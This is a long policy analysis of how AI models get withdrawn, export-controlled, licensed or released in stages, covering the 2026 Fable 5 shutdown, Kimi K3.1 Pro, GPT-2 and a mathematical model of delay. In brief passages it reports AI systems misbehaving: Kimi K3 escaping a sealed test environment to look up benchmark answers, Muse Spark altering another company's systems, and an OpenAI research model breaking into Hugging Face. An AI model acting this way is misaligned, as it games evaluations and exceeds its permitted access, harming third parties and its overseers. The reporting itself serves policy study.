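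Closing Galactica's demo mainly stopped casual users, since capable ones could still download the weights. When Mythos 5 closed, everyone who had access lost it, and nearly all of them were defenders. An attacker who had never had access lost nothing and gained some time while banks and software companies found fewer flaws. The closure would have protected these companies only if someone hostile had obtained access through a partner, or could have used Fable 5 for attacks that were not possible with other public models.

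The shutdown also changed how people thought about relying on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) raises the concern that foreign customers will switch to open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoted it as a model any company could download and run.

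Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the American action. Z.ai could have changed its marketing overnight but must have trained the model before that action, so the release shows only that the company saw a commercial opportunity. The general argument is still sound, because Gemma's removal from AI Studio gave developers a reason to keep their own copies, and the June shutdown gave entire governments the same reason. Neither the developer nor Washington can cut off customers who have switched to downloaded weights.

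Their claim that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of Anthropic's engineers is weaker. They write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, but the American rules do not count citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. The ban probably affected far fewer people, though these may have included some of those best able to fix the jailbreak.

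### Objections to the process

Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by outside experts and for a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic accepted government power over releases but argued that it should come from a law and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter came without warning, contained no evidence and set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back.

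Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The article also raised the suspicion that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities. These facts support the suspicion but don't prove it, because officials could have been both hostile to Anthropic and worried about the jailbreak.

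Loveless, an export lawyer, argued in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This makes sense for a hosted model because the developer can restore access. The closure still does harm while it lasts, and a fair process would limit that harm by setting a deadline for the argument, whereas the June letter applied "until further notice".

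### How the models came back

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a partial return on 26 June. Named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 was still unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

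Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

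Anthropic could apply the new classifier to every Fable 5 user at once. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team could not do the same after it withdrew its model to finish a safety test, because other people were already distributing the old files.

Even so, Anthropic could not take back the answers users had already received or any software they had built with them. A rival could also have collected many answers to train a model of its own, a process called distillation. But it would have had only three days to collect them, so the result would probably have been a partial imitation of Fable 5.

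### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export rules usually concern things that cross a border, but Fable 5's weights stayed where they were. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from all countries.

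American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. According to the Harvard essay, letting someone use Fable 5 is probably not a release, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

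The government could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. But the rules on releases to foreigners leave out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that an answer that helps someone develop a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This would more easily justify blocking particular answers than banning the whole model, but the letter named the models.

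In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered remote use. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may find nothing left to decide, much as the Dutch appeal court did in the case over Fouchier's export licence.

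### What export rules could do about published weights

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. However, the rules do not cover published technology or software, which generally means anything available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The Harvard essay links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. If Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights on Hugging Face on 9 June, the exception would probably have applied by the time Lutnick wrote his letter.

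A licence like Gemma's old one, which made users pass on its restrictions, might still leave some doubt about whether the weights counted as published. It is also unclear what would happen if a developer published the weights after receiving an "is informed" letter, though the government would at least have a legal argument and a company it could penalise.

The United States briefly adopted a control designed for weights. The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last week in office. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold almost no model had passed at the time. *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) discussed the rule the week it was announced.

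The rule exempted published weights. Reddie explains that nobody could contain them once they were public. Another article in Just Security adds a political reason, the intense backlash against a California bill that developers of open models had opposed. The control would thus have covered Fable 5's weights on Anthropic's servers but not those of Gemma or Stable Diffusion, whatever the model's size.

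The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The administration said the rule stifled innovation, and it promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the replacement's form as unclear. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, it had no control written for AI models and had to adapt one meant for other purposes.

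Export law might still limit some uses of published weights indirectly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for the largest models, which need many of them, but a model that runs on a laptop has no such chokepoint.

### The European Commission's power to seek a recall

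European law still applies to a powerful model after its developer publishes the weights. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider first. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

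This power is now in force. Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and Graylin and Rosenwasser date the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission could therefore ask Meta or Google to withdraw a very large open-weight model, and refusing would be expensive.

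A recall could not achieve much once people had downloaded the weights. The Act describes a recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A provider can recall a hosted model by switching it off in Europe. If the weights are public, the provider can only remove its own pages and ask hosting sites to remove copies. The Commission's request does not bind people who have already downloaded the weights.

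| State of the model | US export rules | Article 93 of the EU AI Act | What the developer can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, weights private | Disputed, because users do not receive the technology | Applies | A complete closure that it can reverse |
| Weights finished but unpublished | The clearest fit, though no specific control on weights is in use | May apply if the developer is about to release the model in the EU | A delay or a decision not to publish |
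| Weights public | Generally exempt as published | Applies to the provider | Removal of its own pages, but not of copies |

### From a voluntary framework to licensing

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains the process. The government uses classified tests to decide which models to cover. Developers of those models can then give officials up to 30 days to assess a model before sharing it with trusted partners. The public launch normally comes after the partners get access, so it can be delayed by more than 30 days.

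The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks welcomed it because he thought companies could take part without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on technology policy, thought it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". A writer for Just Security also saw the beginnings of a mandatory system but approved, arguing that any such system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities.

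In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. The next release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, supported his view. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such government vetting to become standard practice in the long run. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

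Adam Conner develops this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence. But the government had shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it openly disliked. Conner thinks any developer would now treat such a request as an order.

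The evidence is good for June and poor for later months. Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence, so "licensing" is an accurate term for that case. OpenAI's case is less certain, because a company might also cooperate to keep a good relationship with a large customer or because it shares the government's concern. Both cases came before the administration finished the framework in early August, and they may have been emergency measures that the framework was meant to replace.

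Nobody outside the process can check, because the administration did not publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained in September that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for information.

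Another Just Security article had predicted in June that courts would immediately stop any permit system without a statutory basis. That did not happen with Anthropic, which disputed the facts but obeyed the letter and negotiated. A company losing customers every day has good reason to accept a quick settlement, and if it does, the court never rules on the government's power.

### Whether the review should cover open-weight models

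The only public detail about the framework's scope is that it apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from safety testing.

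His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake gave version 1.1, a closed model, access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the apparent exemption, it could avoid government review of the new version by publishing the weights, even though it could never withdraw them.

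Opponents say testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This understates the difference, because the company hosting a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights.

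The journalist Tony Peng argued that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. A ban would push a dangerous model into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would not go.

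This would work better against the largest models, which most people can run only on rented servers, than against one that fits on a laptop and can spread over BitTorrent, as LLaMA did. MacCarthy also compares the ban to gun control, but someone who shares a model keeps a copy, unlike someone who sells a gun.

### A licence before the weights go out

The arguments above about what a ban could achieve concern weights that are already public. A government licence would be required before release. The developer would submit the finished model, officials or approved testers would examine it, and the developer could upload the weights only if they agreed. The Dutch government similarly made Fouchier seek permission before publishing his paper.

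Supporters can argue that officials who wrongly hold back a safe model can correct the decision, and the public gets the model some weeks late, whereas nobody can correct a decision to let a dangerous one through. Forrest similarly observes of the Anthropic case that action after a release may fail when the model is open. With a hosted model, the government can wait for evidence of harm because the developer can still switch the model off.

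A licence would also take the decision away from a company that profits from releasing the model. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but another developer with the same results could have published the weights, and no American law clearly prohibited that.

American courts could limit what Congress can do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If weights are a form of speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

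*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a precedent for such protections. In that case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A weight licence modelled on that ruling would put the burden of proof on the government and set a deadline after which the developer could publish. Officials might then have to show a court their evidence about a dangerous capability, though a judge could hear it in private. The letter to Anthropic met none of the *Freedman* requirements.

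Political abuse is a more practical danger. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's campaign early access to a new model, or blocking a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Officials could not favour particular users once weights are public, since anyone can get them, but they could still favour particular developers, and the secret framework would make this hard to detect. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, including open-weight ones, but only with public disclosure and access to the courts.

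Foreign releases are the hardest problem for a national licence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the model was within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures. An American agency could not have stopped that upload. Refusing to license an American model with similar abilities would then keep very little from attackers, and developers who wanted an open model would use the Chinese one.

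China does review models before their release. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and that companies had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that advance review is compatible with rapid progress. But the rule they describe is for services and may not cover a developer who only uploads weights. MacCarthy hopes that China and the United States will cooperate on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons, and suggests making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the American market.

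The argument for a licence is therefore strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no public model from any country can do. Refusing permission then keeps the ability from the public until someone else publishes an equivalent, and defenders can use that time if they have private access, as the Glasswing partners did. For most other models, a refusal would delay release without reducing the risk much. A licensing law could exempt any model that adds little to what people can already download, but officials would have to keep testing the world's open models to know which models qualified.

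## Staged access before weights are published, from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can hold back a model's weights even without a licensing law. In a staged release, it gives access to more people or to more of the model in steps, and can stop after any of them. Suppose Heron's developer opens the web page in March and plans to upload the weights in June. If users discover in April that Heron writes convincing phishing emails, the developer can retrain the model or cancel the upload. After the upload, people would have copies that the developer could not change.

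Waiting to publish the weights can help because the developer may learn something its own tests missed, and other people may use the time to prepare. But the developer loses much of the first benefit if it would publish on the planned date regardless of what it learned, and the second benefit depends on who can use the time.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages, on 14 February 2019. It could extend a sentence or two into several paragraphs of plausible prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. The company had trained the model in four sizes and at first published only the smallest.

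| Version | Weights published | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 14 February 2019 | Concern about misuse of the largest version |
| 355 million | May 2019 | It was sharing the two larger versions with selected research partners |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | It had found no strong evidence of misuse |

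OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). After each earlier stage, OpenAI could still withhold the larger versions, so how people used a smaller model served as evidence about a larger one.

OpenAI looked for signs of misuse in public forums, and considered separately what amateurs, competent programmers and well-funded groups such as state agencies might do. It found people talking about misuse, mostly after the first news reports, but no sign that they had the skill or the plans to carry it out. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Another partner, a group at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI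 also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, but did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone.

Meanwhile, other people were building copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced one in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August, two days after the third stage, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had followed OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A capable person could now get a similar model elsewhere while OpenAI still withheld its own.

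OpenAI released the largest version in November, after concluding that it was only slightly more convincing than the one before it. The credibility scores support that conclusion well. The lack of visible misuse is weaker evidence, because a competent propagandist would not discuss the work in a public forum. Nobody can say how much misuse the delay prevented, since nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February.

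### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI's next open-weight language models were the two gpt-oss models of August 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the company had postponed the release that summer, citing safety. It published the weights on the day it announced the models, without a public trial period, so it had to rely on its own tests before release.

OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. They then trained one version on difficult biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests, where it could write and run programs. Finally, they compared both versions with other open and closed models.

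Even after this training, the model scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both subjects. In biology, it did slightly better than the open models of the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how in biology. The leading models on that test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

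The value of a test like this depends on the attacker it imitates. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they start. OpenAI's researchers had more of most of these than a criminal group would, so their failure to make gpt-oss more dangerous is better evidence than an amateur's failure would be. But they could use only the methods of 2025, and people with the weights can try again whenever someone invents a better one. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

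### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed hacking material

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in two steps. The model was available through Moonshot's apps and API from 23 October 2026, and the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline by posting them on Hugging Face, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day.

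Moonshot had also changed the model itself. According to the company's account, as summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model had become steadily better at exploiting security flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the training tasks. The company removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

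It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

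The removal therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that can break into four out of five programs is still a powerful tool for an attacker. Moonshot argues that an open model should not extend what attackers can already do, and said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. An attacker with that model would gain little from K3.1 Pro, which supports Moonshot's decision to publish but also means that the removal kept little from that attacker.

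It is unclear how long the removal will last. In the joint British experiments, models resisted tampering better when developers left dangerous material out of training than when they added safeguards afterwards. But K3.1 Pro was made by training Kimi K3 further, so some of the knowledge may have been there from the start. A team with enough computing power could train the model on the missing exercises, and the 90.5% score is a rough guide to how much ability that might restore.

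Few people could do this at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 specialised chips. Most users will go through a company that hosts the model, usually as Moonshot published it.

### What twelve days of hosted use can reveal

For twelve days, Moonshot could see every request to K3.1 Pro and could change or close the service. That is long enough to find common faults, since scientists found Galactica's problems in three days. Thousands of users will try questions that a company's testers never thought of, and the company can see from the logs which refusals fail and how often.

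Serious misuse is harder to detect this way. A criminal who knows that the weights will be published has good reason to wait for a private copy, so twelve days without incident would be little evidence of what such people plan to do. Hosted use also shows only how the model behaves as the developer runs it. To learn what it could do after fine-tuning, Moonshot would have to retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and that doesn't require a public trial.

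Outside experts can use the time before weights are published better than ordinary users can. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The previous best open model had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies found that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once given initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

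These results appear to have come out before the weights, since Forkast described the download as still to come. If so, the waiting period produced the independent warning it was meant to, while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, but Moonshot published on schedule. It could have argued that Kimi K3 was far behind American models already on the market, but those models run on their developers' computers, where someone can watch for an attack. No law or agreement required Moonshot to answer the agencies or say what result would have changed its plans.

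Some discoveries also took longer than eleven days. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a sealed-off test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, anyone could download the model. AISI had planned to run one set of its hacking tests only after Moonshot published the weights. A developer could avoid this delay by giving official testers a private copy of the weights before publication, at some risk of a leak.

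On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved the improvement solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The delay therefore could not prevent another well-equipped team from attempting the same thing.

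OpenAI went further in September and cancelled a release. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on the 28th, a day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet its safety standards. No outside users lost access to a model they were using, as they had when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed in June. OpenAI also had a safety standard that the model had to meet before release, whereas Moonshot had announced a release date.

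### Whether delay holds back attackers or defenders

Commey's paper models the argument about delay mathematically, and its results depend on how quickly different people can get the same ability elsewhere. It divides these people into skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs; opportunists, who will misuse a model only if it is easy to obtain; and the many programmers and organisations that defend software.

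If a developer withholds its model, skilled attackers and defenders both look for a substitute. An attacker may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, imitate the model by distillation, or use a foreign model. A hospital's security team can't use many of these routes because it has to obey the law and has less money. Commey writes λ_S for the rate at which skilled attackers find an adequate substitute and λ_D for the rate at which defenders do. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months. q_S and q_D measure how useful the model is to each group.

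The main result assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. Under that assumption, withholding gives skilled attackers more time with the ability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D, where earlier months of access count for more than later ones.

We can also ask how much a release would add for each group by a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). A release helps only those who would otherwise have gone without, so it adds, on average,

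q × e^(−λt).

Suppose the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1) and we look one year ahead. The middle column below uses Commey's numbers, and the last column swaps them.

| | Attackers find substitutes slowly | Attackers find substitutes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' rate and average wait | 0.2 per year, 5 years | 1.5 per year, 8 months |
| Defenders' rate and average wait | 1.5 per year, 8 months | 0.2 per year, 5 years |
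| What release adds for attackers | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| What release adds for defenders | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Whom withholding mainly holds back | Attackers | Defenders |

In the middle column, most defenders will have something equivalent within the year anyway, so publishing the weights would mainly help attackers. In the last column, most attackers will have found another way to get access, and the people still waiting for it are those who would not steal a model or break a contract.

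In July 2026, Hugging Face faced a situation like the one in the last column. An AI agent broke into part of its systems, and the company wanted to use other AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models as the main cause of the break-in. In this case, safeguards restricted the victim while the intruder had the stronger tool, but as Commey acknowledges, one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

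Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is meant to avoid this problem. Commey calculates the chance that it works. The chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which they deploy it and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

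If defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps. In Commey's basic scenario, where defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time and a twelve-day head start about 8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's twelve days gave defenders less of an advantage than a twelve-day head start would, because attackers could use the service too.

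### Opportunists and unmeasured quantities

This does not prove that developers should publish whenever attackers find substitutes quickly. Opportunists have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so the release still adds slightly more for them (0.68 against 0.61).

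Commey compared four policies for model weights: keeping permanent control, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. When Commey widened the range, permanent control was best in 32% of combinations, almost as many as publishing with safeguards.

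Safeguards do well in this comparison because they still discourage opportunists, even though skilled attackers can remove them. But they also inconvenience defenders somewhat.

The model is more useful for identifying what needs to be measured than for guiding any one release. Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take, or how many opportunists a release creates. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, so it leaves out a leak or foreign release that gives everyone the ability on the same day. That may be the most common way for either group to get it.

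The missing numbers matter more because developers have their own interests. A company that sells subscriptions earns money from keeping its model private whether or not this makes anyone safer, and Commey warns that it may restrict access more than the public interest requires. A company that wants its model to become the industry standard may be tempted to restrict access too little.

### Proposals for tiers of access

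Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with tiers of access, so that a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds an agreed risk threshold but is valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download its weights, after applying much as they now do for human genetic data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

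The two restricted tiers offer very different protection. Vetted downloads resemble the IBBIS scheme for sensitive biological data, and a single leak could defeat them, as happened with LLaMA. A sandbox largely avoids that risk, but it is less convenient for scientists who want to study a model's internals, and someone has to pay for the computers. Özcan and colleagues accept these drawbacks, and also that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

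They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, together with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. Without common thresholds, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes one that is just as dangerous. They thought this was already happening in 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons and DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

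Commey proposed in 2026 that a developer that gives defenders a head start should decide when to end it based on results, such as tested repairs to important software, rather than a set date. The developer should also state in advance which groups the delay is meant to hold back and what evidence would make it reconsider, such as a new foreign model or proof that users have removed the safeguards. Commey also proposed that security teams that respond to emergencies should have a vetted model on their own computers, or a way to get a hosted model's restrictions lifted quickly.

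Moonshot could have adopted much of this without a new institution. In October, it could have announced that it would publish K3.1 Pro's weights once outside testers had retrained the model for hacking and found that it scored no higher than the best open rival. Moonshot would then have lost control of its launch date, which is presumably why developers prefer to announce a fixed date.

### How long a delay lasts when rivals publish

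The main objection to all these schemes is that a delay stops protecting anyone once a rival publishes an equally capable model. Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2 about six months after it was announced in 2019. Several groups now measure how far open models are behind closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a combined set of benchmarks and counts back to the day a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December it still led the open models, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cited an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

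The gap is somewhat longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In its tests the year before, the gap had been six to ten months.

A company that keeps a new ability behind its own interface can therefore expect the public to have something similar within about two to seven months. That is enough time to fix some of the flaws an AI model finds, but not to replace old software in every hospital. These figures count from the day a closed model became publicly available, so the company can give defenders more time by granting them access before the public launch.

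A developer that plans to publish its weights needs to estimate instead how long it will be until someone else publishes an equally capable open model, which can be a very short time. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, and on 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which roughly tied with it on general benchmarks. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, the public would have had GLM-5.3 by the end of August. Never publishing Kimi K3 would then have delayed public access to that level of general ability by about a month.

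The objection is much weaker when a developer uses the delay to learn about its model. If the developer discovers in the second week that the model breaks out of test environments, it can correct the fault before companies build products on the model, regardless of what rivals have published.

Moonshot and Z.ai can each justify publishing weights by saying that the other will soon release an equal model anyway. If every developer reasons this way, the prediction comes true partly because they all act on it. In 2019, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's for their own language models. In 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai each chose to wait between eleven days and two weeks before publishing weights. If they agreed on what outside testers must examine in that time, neither would fall far behind the other by halting a release over a bad result.

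## What the cases have in common and where the life-science comparison fails

The table compares five withdrawals of AI models with two attempts to hold back life-science findings.

| Case | Withdrawn or withheld | Still available | Who decided | Time after release | Who lost access | Which harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Web demo | Code and weights | Meta's research team, after criticism | Third day | People who could not install a model | Mistaken trust in false answers, until ChatGPT opened |
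| Gemma, 2025 | Access page in AI Studio | API and weights | Google, after a senator's complaint | Months | Visitors who did not write code | False accusations under Google's name |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Official download pages | Other people's copies | Microsoft's researchers, after missing a test | Hours | People who did not look for a copy | Probably very little |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Official download page | Other people's copies | Runway | About 22 months | People who followed old links | Perhaps some casual misuse |
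| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | All access | Nothing | The US Commerce Department and Anthropic | Three days | Everyone, for two to three weeks | Probably very little, if Anthropic's tests were right |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Methods and data, for some months | Both papers in full, from mid-2012 | US advisers, then the journals | Before publication | Laboratories waiting for the details | None that anyone has shown |
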